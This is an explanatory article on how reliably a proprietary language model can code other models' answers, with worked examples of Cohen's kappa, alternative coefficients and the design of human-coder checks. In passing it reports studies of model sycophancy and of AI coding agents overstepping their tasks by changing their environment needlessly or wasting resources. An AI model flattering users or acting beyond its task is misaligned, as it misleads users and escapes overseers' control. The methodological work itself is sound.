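# Using one proprietary model to judge other models' behaviour: how reliable it is and what checks against human coders can show

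## Why researchers let one model code the answers of others

LLM-as-a-judge means using one large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to grade or classify text that other language models have written. Researchers use it, among other things, to compare how models from different companies behave, such as how often each one refuses a request or tells users what they want to hear. These comparisons use free-text answers, often thousands of them, and the grading model, or judge, sorts them all.

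Social scientists have long called this sorting "coding", which has nothing to do with programming. Coding an answer means assigning it to a category that the researchers defined in advance, such as "refuses" or "flatters the user". Often a single closed-weight model does all the coding. The company that makes such a model keeps its weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through the company's service. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Anybody can download an open-weight model, store it and run it again later.

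### From prompts to rates

Suppose researchers want to know which of two companies' models, A or B, more often goes along with a user's mistaken belief. They write 2,000 prompts that each contain a false belief. In one, the user says the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks for help with a school talk about it. Both models answer every prompt, which makes 4,000 answers.

Next the researchers write a codebook, which contains the definitions and decision rules that every coder will apply. The easy cases take a line each. An answer that admires the user's knowledge and builds the talk on it is a yes, and an answer that corrects the error is a no. Most of the work goes into harder cases, such as an answer that compliments the user and then corrects the error, or one that writes the talk with neither praise nor correction. If the codebook has no rule for these cases, the human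 coders and the judge model will each apply their own.

The judge receives the codebook, one prompt and one answer, and returns yes or no. After 4,000 rounds, the researchers compare the two models' shares of yes codes.

Before relying on the result, the researchers have people recode 100 answers from each model with the same codebook, without seeing the judge's codes. No human codes the other 3,800 answers. The researchers report raw agreement, the share of answers that the judge and the human coders coded the same way, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the two coders' category frequencies would produce by chance. Suppose kappa is high, and the judge has marked a clearly larger share of A's answers than of B's as flattering. The researchers would like to conclude that A flatters more.

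*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) studies sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in seven models, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the responses, and three people coded 70 items from each dataset as a check. Two of the seven models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, were also made by OpenAI.

The simplest kind of code is yes or no. *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading with language models, also supports ordered levels and unordered categories. On an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5, a judge can give most answers the same score, which then does little to distinguish them.

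### Coding one answer and choosing between two

Much of what researchers know about model judges comes from pairwise comparison, not coding. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. This produces a win rate without anyone having to define a category. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, distinguish this from single-answer grading, where the judge scores one answer by itself. Coding belongs with single-answer grading.

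Comparing two answers and coding one at a time are prone to different errors. A judge that compares answers can lean towards whichever comes first. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. A judge that codes one answer at a time avoids this problem, but it has to decide how much flattery is enough for a yes, and the measured rate depends on that decision. Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results if the judge model changed. They also pointed out that the number of pairs grows quadratically with the number of models. With seven models, each prompt gives 21 pairs to compare but only seven answers to code. Coding is the natural choice for a large study that wants rates of a particular behaviour, though evidence about pairwise judges only partly applies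 to it.

### How a closed model got the job

Human coding is slow. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of an AI agent that helps people reflect, says that labelling its 17,930 conversational turns by hand "was not practical". At one minute a turn, one coder would need about 300 hours to label each turn once. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool from the research organisation RAND, says that model graders are orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than non-expert humans. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik paid about $0.001 to $0.015 per judgment, depending on the model. At those prices, coding all 4,000 answers from A and B would cost about $4 to $60.

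Besides low cost, researchers needed some reason to trust the codes, and the early reason was a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They had six models answer 80 open-ended questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two answers was better. GPT-4, a closed model from OpenAI, judged the same pairs. On the first question of each conversation, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice.

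This result was striking for its time, but it's a narrow basis for what followed. The votes were about general helpfulness, and Zheng and colleagues wrote that they had largely neglected safety. They expected, but did not show, that changing the prompt would extend the method to honesty and harmlessness. Agreement also fell from near 100% when one model was much better than the other to about 70% when the two were close, which is when a comparison most needs a good judge.

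The practice spread anyway. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a follow-up benchmark of 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote on them. GPT-4 again judged the answers, and its scores tracked the visitors' votes better than other common automatic benchmarks did. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls LLM-as-a-judge the dominant way of evaluating language models.

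Researchers now tend to compare candidate models with human coders before choosing a judge. *WebCompass* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written web programming, tested three Claude models against human scores on 200 samples. The most expensive, at $4.66 a task, correlated with the human scores at 0.93 to 0.96, while the cheapest, at $1.02, reached 0.76 to 0.81. The team chose the more expensive one. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* tested four candidates under a rule set before anyone looked at the scores. To qualify for a code, a model's agreement with the human answer key could be at most .05 lower than the two humans' agreement with each other. The team's mid-priced choice failed on two rare codes that depended on whether an idea came from the participant or the agent, so the team used a more capable closed model, Claude Sonnet 5, for those. When researchers select for agreement with humans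 and can afford the price, they often choose a leading company's closed model.

Using a single judge also means that every company's answers are coded with the same reading of the codebook, whereas two judges who split the answers might draw the line in different places. However, the single judge usually belongs to the same family as some of the models being compared. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of how language models handle new Korean words, addresses this in two ways. In one part, Claude Opus 5 judged most models and a GPT model judged the Claude family, so that no Claude model judged its own family. In the part on freshly coined words, Claude Opus 5 classified everything and a GPT model served as second annotator.

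Some studies use more than one judge but still rely only on closed models. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) used GPT-4o to code the answers and Claude to recode 250 of them. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a comparison of sixty models, used six judges, all closed models from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Getting the same codes and getting the right ones

Codes are reliable if the same answers get the same codes again, whether from the same judge on a second run or from another coder using the same codebook. They are valid if they capture the behaviour the researchers set out to measure. A judge that returned yes exactly when an answer contained the words "great question" would be perfectly reliable, but it would miss answers that accepted the claim about the Great Wall without using those words.

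Zheng and colleagues found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency under swapped answer order from 65% to 77.5%. They still kept the plain prompt as their default, partly because of cost and partly because "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, defines a benchmark's reliability as the share of the variation in its scores that comes from the systems under test, rather than from noise in the questions, the raters and other sources. By this definition, a biased judge could increase reliability. If it consistently codes model A's answers more harshly than model B's, its bias looks like a stable difference between the two models.

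Cohen's kappa between a judge model and a human coder measures reliability, meaning how well the two agree. It is evidence of validity only if the human codes are themselves valid. If the codebook is loose and both coders count ordinary politeness as flattery, kappa will be high even though the flattery rates are wrong.

### The argument from kappa to a difference between models

To get from a kappa on 200 answers to a claim about two companies' models, researchers rely on four premises, whether or not they write them down:

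1. A high kappa means that the judge makes few errors.
2. The human labels are sound, and so is the sample that the humans coded.
3. The judge's errors fall alike on every company's answers.
4. The judge that the researchers checked is the one that others can rerun.

The conclusion is that the measured differences belong to the models.

Kappa measures the judge's agreement with human coders, so it reveals the judge's errors only to the extent that the human labels are correct. It applies to the 3,800 unchecked answers only to the extent that the 200 checked ones resemble them. Comparing models A and B also assumes that the judge's errors fall evenly on both. If the judge wrongly codes 100 of the 4,000 answers as flattery, most people would call that 2.5% error rate excellent. But if all 100 are A's, they add five percentage points to A's rate and nothing to B's. Being able to rerun the judge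 matters mostly to other researchers. A second team that finds a different gap can't tell whether A and B have changed or the judge has, unless it can run the old judge.

Published checks mainly test the first premise, and even there one overall figure can hide large differences. On 150 judgments in *KoAGE*, the judge and a human expert agreed 81.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. The kappa was 0.85 for answers to a word shown alone and 0.57 for definitions of a word in use. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies about coercive control in nine languages, found a similar spread between codes. Against a human consensus on 542 replies, the automated codes reached a kappa of 0.91 for the overall outcome and 0.65 for whether the reply countered the user's self-blame. If agreement can vary this much with the task or the code, there is no obvious reason to assume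 that it stays constant from one company's answers to the next. These studies at least report a comparison with human coders, which *Conduct Under Pressure* observes is missing from many results from LLM judges.

### Google's guidance of October 2026

Companies that use judges on their own products have begun to audit those judges. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reported a three-part method from Google. A team first runs the judge several times on the same output to check whether the scores stay consistent. It then compares the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance, because a lenient judge looks accurate whenever most of the test items are fine. Finally, it uses more than one judge, either giving each a single criterion or running at least two different models on the same output and checking where they disagree. Google also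 warned that judges may overrate their own outputs and those of related models.

Google's *Build an expert judge*, an undated guide for web developers, gives similar advice with specific numbers. It recommends that experts label 30 to 50 samples and refine their criteria until the kappa among them is at least 0.61. The team later tests the judge on 15 to 20 new samples, and realigns it whenever the underlying model changes rather than assuming that the earlier check still holds.

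To save time, the guide lets a language model write the first labels, which the experts then correct. This would be risky in a comparison of A and B, since the labels could agree with the judge partly because the experts had seen a model's answer first. When Zheng and colleagues showed people a GPT-4 judgment that contradicted their own, the people were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Google's advice is also for teams testing their own application, where all the answers have one source. Researchers comparing A and B would need a separate agreement figure for each company's answers, which neither the guide nor the method Lagonsin described includes.

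## Cohen's kappa and what it measures

The premise that a high kappa means few errors is easiest to test with numbers. Suppose the human check of models A and B, with 100 answers from each, came out as follows, where "yes" means that an answer flatters the user:

| | Judge: yes | Judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: yes | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Humans: no | 14 | 146 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

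The table pools both models' answers, so nobody can tell from it whether one model attracts more of the judge's errors than the other.

### From raw agreement to kappa

The codes match on 36 + 146 = 182 of the 200 answers, a raw agreement of 0.91. Some of these matches would have happened by chance. The humans coded 20% of the answers as flattery and the judge coded 25%. If the judge had assigned its 50 yes codes at random, it would have matched a human yes on about 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the answers and a human no on about 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, for a chance agreement of 0.65.

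Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts chance agreement (p_e) from observed agreement (p_o) and rescales what is left:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The denominator is the largest possible gain over chance agreement. In the example, kappa is 0.26 / 0.35 = 0.74, so the judge achieved about three quarters of that gain. A kappa of 1 means that every code matches. A kappa of 0 means that the codes match only as often as random codes with the same frequencies would, and a negative kappa means that they match less often than that.

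The level of chance agreement in kappa is an assumption. As Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement*, nobody observes this baseline separately from the data. It comes from a model of how coders would assign codes if they had no real agreement, and most disputes about kappa concern that model.

### What a kappa of 0.74 amounts to

Researchers usually interpret kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Agreement is poor at 0 or below, and five equal bands cover the values above that: slight (up to 0.20), fair (up to 0.40), moderate (up to 0.60), substantial (up to 0.80) and almost perfect. The 0.61 in Google's guide for web developers is at the bottom of the "substantial" band. The bands are conventions, and according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary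 but still recommended them as a guideline.

No band corresponds to a particular number of errors. The judge in the example has "substantial" agreement with the humans and makes few errors across the 200 answers as a whole. But the study is counting the yes codes, and 14 of the judge's 50, or 28%, are wrong by the human labels. Its codes give a flattery rate of 25%, compared with 20% from the human codes.

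Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. A judge that missed 14 flattering answers and wrongly added four would get the same 0.74, while reporting a rate five points too low. A judge whose errors cancel out doesn't get a higher kappa. If the 36 shared yeses and 146 shared noes stay the same and the 18 disagreements are split evenly, the judge and the humans report the same rate, 22.5%, and kappa is 0.742. If all 18 are false alarms by the judge, it reports 27% against the humans' 18%, and kappa rises slightly, to 0.745. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, at a given raw agreement, kappa is lower when two coders use the categories at the same rates as each other than when their rates differ. The difference is tiny in this example, but in a study whose main result is a rate, it favours the judge with the less accurate rate.

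### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose the researchers code something less common, such as answers that insult the user. The humans find six cases among 200 answers. The judge finds two of those six and flags 14 that the humans did not, and both code the other 180 as no. Raw agreement is again 182 out of 200, or 0.91. But chance agreement rises to about 0.895, because two coders who nearly always say no will nearly always agree, so kappa falls to 0.14.

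Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases, if nearly all the cases fall into one category. Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, or the kappa paradox, and it's common in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the 53 matches were yeses, but 0.77 when 27 were yeses and 26 were noes. In a teaching example from the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, 94 schoolchildren said twice whether they had ever smoked, once on paper and once in an interview. Their answers matched 91% of the time. With about two thirds of the children saying yes, kappa works out at 0.80.

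Many researchers consider this unfair. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* argues that if two coders give nearly every item the same code because nearly every item deserves it, kappa gives them no credit for recognising that. Kappa also calculates chance agreement as if coders guessed on every item, which they don't. Several recent AI studies have acted on such objections. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) replaced kappa with Gwet's AC1, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out of its main results because its validation sets were deliberately lopsided.

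RewardBench is a benchmark of paired answers in which one is known to be better. Its standard loader always puts the better answer first, so the correct label is always "A" and every judge gets a kappa of zero, however good it is. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, their judges got kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

The judge found only two of the six insults, and seven out of eight of its yes codes were wrong. A judge that coded every answer "no" without reading it would have reached a raw agreement of 97%, six points higher than the actual judge. In kappa's favour, it stays low for both judges, which seems about right. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) blames the prevalence paradox for kappas as low as 0.000, which it found where one annotator had given every item the dominant code. That annotator may have been right nearly every time, but giving every item the same code provides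 no evidence that they can tell the categories apart.

Rarity alone accounts for well over half of the fall in kappa from 0.74 to 0.14, and the judge's failure to find four of the six insults accounts for most of the rest. In the flattery example, the judge's sensitivity, the share of true cases it marks as cases, was 36 out of 40, or 0.90. Its specificity, the share of non-cases it marks as non-cases, was 146 out of 160, or 0.91. If a judge had the same rates when coding a behaviour that occurs in 3% of answers, its kappa would be about 0.35.

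A low kappa on a rare category is therefore little evidence either way about whether the judge can recognise that category. With only six cases, a confidence interval around this kappa would be very wide.

### 98% agreement and no case in common

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with real judges in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*. Their benchmark measures how often AI coding agents overstep their task. For four kinds of misbehaviour, a language model reads the agent's log and decides whether the misbehaviour occurred. To check these judgements, three people labelled 200 logs, and the majority label counted as the human answer. The table gives each judge's raw agreement with the human answer, followed by kappa.

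| Judge | Reads too few or too many files | Fails the instructions | Changes its environment needlessly | Wastes resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.5%, 0.85 | 72.0%, 0.37 | 92.5%, −0.01 | 93.5%, −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.0%, −0.01 | 70.5%, −0.03 | 74.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the negative values largely to the prevalence paradox, since agents rarely changed their environment or wasted resources on most tasks. That is partly right, but if the percentages and kappas come from the same labels, Sonnet and the humans also never flagged the same log for an environment change. They disagreed on 2% of the 200 logs, which is four logs, and even one log flagged by both would have put kappa above 0.3 instead of at −0.01. The negative value also means that the humans flagged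 at most three logs, which is too few to establish whether a judge recognises a behaviour.

The same calculation gives a worse result for Gemini 3 Flash. It disagreed with the humans on 15 logs, so it must have flagged at least 12 for environment changes, and the human majority confirmed none of them. The benchmark's published rates are based on Gemini 3 Flash's judgements, including the finding that one agent compromised its environment in 53% of runs on one group of tasks. The human labels provide no support for that 53% figure, despite the 92.5% agreement.

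Rarity can't explain the differences in kappa in the file-reading column, because all three judges labelled the same logs and were compared with the same human labels. Gemini's kappa was 0.85 and Sonnet's was 0.08. Gemini's figures imply that roughly one log in seven belonged to the less common category, so a judge that gave every log the same label would have agreed with the humans about 86% of the time. Sonnet and DeepSeek did no better than that. Kappa shows that only Gemini could do this task, while a raw agreement of 85% makes the other two look competent.

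For wasted resources, raw agreement is more useful than kappa. Sonnet agreed with the humans on 98% of the logs and DeepSeek on 48%, yet their kappas are −0.01 and 0.01. DeepSeek wrongly flagged about half of the logs, while Sonnet wrongly flagged three at most. With so few true cases, kappa stays near zero however many of the other logs a judge wrongly flags. Specificity or the four counts behind each kappa would have shown the difference.

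### Other coefficients and when they fit

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. For yes/no codes, chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of yes codes across the two coders. It never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as a category becomes rare. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at 0.5. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The coefficients for the two examples, and for a judge that codes every answer "no" in the insult example, are given below.

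| | Flattery | Insults | Insults, judge always codes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| PABAK | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Youden's J | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0 |

AC1 is higher for insults than for flattery, although the judge missed most of the insults. It is highest for the judge that never codes yes. Menzner and Leidner note that AC1 can be positive even when two coders choose their codes independently. If each coder codes yes at random 5% of the time, they will agree on about 90% of items, and AC1 will be about 0.90 while kappa is zero.

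AC1 makes sense when a correct "no" is valuable in itself. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers working through a checklist of possible defects, where almost every box should stay empty. AC1 is a poor way to show that a judge can find a rare behaviour. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the Landis and Koch bands don't apply to AC1, so a value of 0.90 is not "almost perfect" in their sense.

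Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance and reporting raw agreement and the frequency of each category beside it. One coefficient will usually look better than the others, so researchers who choose after seeing the results may be tempted to switch. Menzner and Leidner also suggest looking at agreement separately for yes and no. Positive agreement is twice the number of shared yeses divided by the total number of yes codes from both coders. It is 0.80 for flattery and 0.18 for insults, while negative agreement, the same calculation for no, is about 0.95 for both. Reporting these two measures, which don't require a model of chance, would have settled much of the argument about rare categories.

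Weighted kappa is for ordered scales. Unweighted kappa treats ratings of 3 and 4 as disagreeing just as much as ratings of 1 and 4. With quadratic weights, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a three-step disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-step disagreement. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), the raters' disagreements on one scale were all between levels 2 and 3, and the quadratic kappa was 0.912, higher than the unweighted value. The weighted figure is fair if the study reports average scores. If it reports the share of items at level 3 or above, each of these disagreements affects whether an item is counted and can change the result.

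Krippendorff's alpha allows for more than two coders, missing codes, and different measures of how far apart two codes are. With two coders, unordered categories and no missing codes, it is usually close to kappa, but on an ordered scale the gap can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared LLM judges with human raters of legal search results at Bloomberg, on a scale from 1 to 4. For the same ratings, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.35, an alpha of 0.70, and an AC2 (the version of AC1 for ordered scales) of 0.78 with quadratic weights. It gave the same score as the humans only 56% of the time, so reporting "agreement of 0.78" without naming the statistic can mislead readers.

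For a study that compares how often models do something, Youden's J has the best claim. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that it is the right basis for choosing a judge for such comparisons. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks judges in the same order. The reason is a line of algebra:

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate

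If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models' answers, the first term cancels when the researchers subtract one model's rate from the other's, so the measured gap is J times the true gap. With the flattery judge's J of 0.81, a true gap of ten points would be measured as about eight. Kappa doesn't directly give the factor by which the gap shrinks.

J has drawbacks too. It takes the human labels as the truth, whereas kappa treats the two coders alike. Its sensitivity term also depends only on the cases that the humans found. They found six insults, so if the judge had caught one more of them, J would have risen from 0.26 to 0.43.

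### Correlation is not agreement

Some studies, such as WebCompass, validate a judge by correlation instead. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If a judge scores every answer exactly one point lower than a human does, their scores correlate perfectly but never agree. This doesn't change how the answers rank, but it can badly distort an estimate of how many reach a given score.

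In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025) tested 54 models as judges on 1,994 answers, each of which three people had scored 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. The scores from 36 of the models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Han and colleagues then compared each judge's kappa with the kappas between the human scorers, which averaged 0.801. Only 27 of the 36 had a kappa within one standard deviation of that average or higher.

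This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The nine judges that failed had kappas of 0.71 to 0.75, which Landis and Koch would call substantial, and the judges with the highest correlations generally also had the highest kappas. The two measures differ more clearly lower down the list, where two small models had the same correlation, 0.67, but kappas of 0.53 and 0.62. The paper's most extreme example, a judge with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45, is hypothetical.

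In the Bloomberg study, LLaMA2-70B ranked documents in roughly the same order as the human raters but seldom gave them the same scores. Its rank correlation with the humans was 0.68, second only to GPT-4o's 0.73. Yet its scores matched theirs only 26% of the time, about what random guessing on a four-point scale would achieve, and its kappa was 0.07. Pradhan and colleagues recommend rank correlation for checking whether a judge puts documents in the right order. LLaMA2-70B may well have been useful for that, but it would have been useless for counting how many documents deserved a 4.

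### Twenty-one judges and the missing ties

Norman and colleagues ran the largest test of the gap between raw agreement and kappa, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. One benchmark was MT-Bench, the set of questions and human votes that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. The judges' raw agreement with those votes ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

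Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement. They put chance agreement at about one third because MT-Bench has three labels (A is better, B is better, tie) in roughly balanced proportions. But with chance agreement of 1/3, a raw agreement of 0.849 gives a kappa of 0.77, not their 0.511. Even with two balanced labels and chance agreement of 0.5, kappa would be 0.70. Chance correction alone would give 0.511 only if chance agreement were 0.69, which would require roughly an 80/20 split between two labels. They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but when coders have similar label frequencies, balance minimizes it.

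Ties are the more likely explanation. Norman and colleagues exclude every pair the humans called a tie from raw agreement, but they apparently calculated kappa on all pairs. Ties are hard for judges. GPT-4's agreement with humans dropped from 85% to 66% when Zheng and colleagues included them. With 66% agreement and a chance agreement of one third, kappa is 0.49, which is within the range of the 21 judges. This is only rough evidence, because Zheng and colleagues also counted a pair as a tie if GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

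RewardBench has no tie label, so it can be used to check the effect of chance correction alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement there was 0.956. With a chance agreement of 0.5, kappa should be 0.91, and the reported value is 0.898. The same calculation comes within 0.05 of the reported kappa for all 21 judges, so chance correction works as expected where there are no ties to leave out. On MT-Bench, chance correction probably accounts for about half of Gemini's fall from 0.849 raw agreement to a kappa of 0.511. Including ties would lower agreement to about 0.67, and correcting for chance would account for the rest of the fall.

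Codebooks often include a category such as "unclear" or "partly", and researchers who drop those answers before calculating raw agreement will get an inflated figure. Raw agreement and kappa should be calculated from the same answers.

The study also shows that a judge's kappa can vary widely between tasks. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.45 on MT-Bench, 0.75 on RewardBench and 0.31 on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A kappa from another task is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will code flattery.

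Consistency across repeated runs does not rule out systematic error either. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 is perfect consistency. But when the judges saw every pair in both orders, so that each position should have won half the time, Qwen's split was about 69 to 31. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a split of about 62 to 38, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no preference for either position. The two Gemini models still had similar kappas on MT-Bench, 0.437 and 0.447.

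## How to check a judge against human coders

In the flattery example, 40 of the 200 checked answers count as flattering only because the human coders labelled them that way. The second premise requires those labels and that sample to be sound, which depends largely on decisions researchers make before coding begins.

### Designing the check

A check needs at least two human coders. If a single coder disagrees with the judge about an answer, nobody can tell whether the judge misread it, the coder made a mistake, or the codebook allowed both readings. A second person who codes the same answers independently helps to distinguish these cases. The agreement between the two coders also provides a baseline for the judge's agreement with humans. A judge-human kappa of 0.60 is poor if the two coders reach 0.90 with each other, but about as good as anyone could expect if they reach 0.62.

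The coders shouldn't see the judge's codes, which could sway them, and they should code from scratch instead of approving or rejecting whatever the judge flagged. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, used a language model to match pieces of a translated text to their source. Their annotator checked every piece, including those the model had left unmatched, because a match the model missed "leaves no row to tick". In the flattery study, coders who reviewed only the judge's 50 yes codes would find its 14 false alarms but none of its four misses.

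Coders also shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. Someone who expects model A to flatter may code its borderline answers as flattery but not model B's, which would create a difference between the models that comes only from the coding. Researchers can remove the models' names and shuffle all the answers into one list. Formatting or recurring phrases may still reveal which model wrote an answer, so it's worth asking the coders afterwards to guess. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding worked.

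Coders usually need practice, which usually exposes gaps in the codebook. The practice answers have to stay out of the test, because any rule the coders wrote to settle one of those answers will settle it again in the test. After practice, the researchers should freeze both the codebook and the judge's prompt.

Researchers also need a rule for settling disagreements between the human coders. The kappa between the coders must come from the codes they gave before any discussion, but sensitivity and specificity require a single human code for each answer. Three coders can vote, while two can discuss the answer or pass it to a third person. The researchers should choose the rule in advance, since anyone who already knows the judge's code could settle close cases to match it.

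### Two hundred comments in *The As-If Machine*

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took most of these steps in *The As-If Machine*. They built an AI system that helps people write a story about how a policy failure would affect their own lives. The system changed attitudes towards satellite cybersecurity more than attitudes towards science funding, perhaps because people's views on science funding were already settled. To investigate, the team had GPT-4.1-mini, a closed OpenAI model, read 1,264 participants' comments and code whether each person's attitude was settled before the task. The judge coded 13.7% of participants in the science study and 6.5% in the satellite study as having settled attitudes.

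People wrote these comments, so there was no model name to hide. Otherwise the setup is like the comparison of A and B, with one judge, two groups of texts and a difference between two rates.

Two human coders drafted the codebook together and practised on three batches of 20 comments, discussing every disagreement and revising the rules. After that, nobody changed the codebook or the judge's prompt. The coders then independently coded 200 new comments without seeing the judge's codes.

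The team drew 100 of these comments at random. The judge found settled attitudes in only 10.3% of all comments, so a random sample of 200 would have contained only about 20 comments with settled attitudes. To get more of them, the team made up the other 100 from 55 comments that a draft of the judge's prompt had coded as settled and 45 that it had coded as not settled.

The table gives kappa for each pair of coders, followed by raw agreement. Ashkinaze and colleagues published the first two columns, and subtracting the random comments' counts from the totals gives the third.

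| | All 200 | 100 random | 100 enriched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A and coder B | 0.83, 92.5% | 0.80, 96% | 0.78, 89% |
| Judge and coder A | 0.91, 96% | 0.71, 95% | 0.94, 97% |
| Judge and coder B | 0.80, 91.5% | 0.66, 93% | 0.80, 90% |

On all 200 comments, the judge looks interchangeable with a human coder. On the random comments, the only ones that represent the full data, its kappa falls to 0.71 with coder A (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.93) and 0.66 with coder B (0.39 to 0.86), while the kappa between the two humans barely changes.

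### Why enrichment raised the judge's kappa

The prevalence problem partly explains this. The judge and coder B agreed slightly less often on the enriched comments than on the random ones, yet their kappa was higher. About half of the enriched comments were yeses, which lowered chance agreement from 0.80 to 0.50.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the kappa between the two humans didn't rise with it. The other part is that the team selected the enriched comments using the judge's own labels, which can inflate agreement with the judge, as Ashkinaze and colleagues point out. The published counts show how. The judge missed five of the 13 settled attitudes that coder B found among the random comments, but only four of the 49 that coder B found among the enriched comments.

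A study that reported only the enriched half would put the judge's sensitivity, measured against coder B, at 92% instead of the 62% found in the random half. The difference comes from how the comments were selected, not from the judge becoming better at finding settled attitudes. The judge can only miss a case among the comments it codes as no, and there were 90 of those in the random half but 49 in the enriched half. Enrichment added many cases the judge had already found and few it had overlooked.

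An enriched sample is still useful if each comment is weighted by the number of comments it represents. Across all 200 comments, weighting the judge's yes codes to 10.3% of the total and its no codes to 89.7% gives kappas of about 0.82 with coder A and 0.67 with coder B. With the same weights, the judge found about three quarters of the comments that A coded yes and three fifths of those that B did. These figures are approximate because the team selected the comments using labels from a draft prompt, not the final one.

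### The coder who wrote the prompt

The judge agreed more closely with coder A, who had written the judge's prompt from the codebook with suggestions from an AI assistant. The two humans disagreed on 15 of the 200 comments, and the judge must have matched A on 12 of these and B on the other three. If the judge had been equally likely to match either coder, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

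A likely reason is that anyone who turns a codebook into a prompt has to decide what its vaguer phrases mean. Coder A would have written those decisions into the prompt and then applied them when coding. These data also can't rule out that coder A was more careful than coder B. Still, the kappa of 0.80 with coder B is the safer guide to how well the judge would agree with a new person who had only the codebook. The simplest remedy is for someone who won't code the test answers to write the prompt.

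### How precise is a kappa?

A kappa from 200 answers is an estimate, and a different 200 would give a different figure. The simplest standard error treats raw agreement (p_o) as a proportion of n independent answers and chance agreement (p_e) as fixed:

standard error ≈ √(p_o × (1 − p_o) / n) / (1 − p_e)

In the flattery example, raw agreement was 0.91 and chance agreement was 0.65, which gives a kappa of 0.74. The numerator of the standard error formula is √(0.91 × 0.09 / 200), or about 0.020, and dividing it by 1 − 0.65 gives a standard error of about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of kappa, from 0.63 to 0.86.

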